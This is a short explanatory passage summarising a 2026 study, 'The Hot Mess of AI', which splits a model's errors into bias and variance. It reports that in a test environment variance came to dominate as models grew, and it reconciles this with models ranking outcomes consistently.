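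*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) considers the opposite possibility, that more intelligent systems behave less as if they had a single goal. It divides a model's errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. Suppose PRESS is the right first action and an experimenter asks a model to choose ten times. If it picks BUILD every time, the error is all bias, and the model looks like an agent with the wrong goal. If it keeps switching between PRESS and BUILD, much of the error is variance, and no single goal explains its choices. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

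The two findings are compatible because a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still make erratic mistakes when trying to bring them about.
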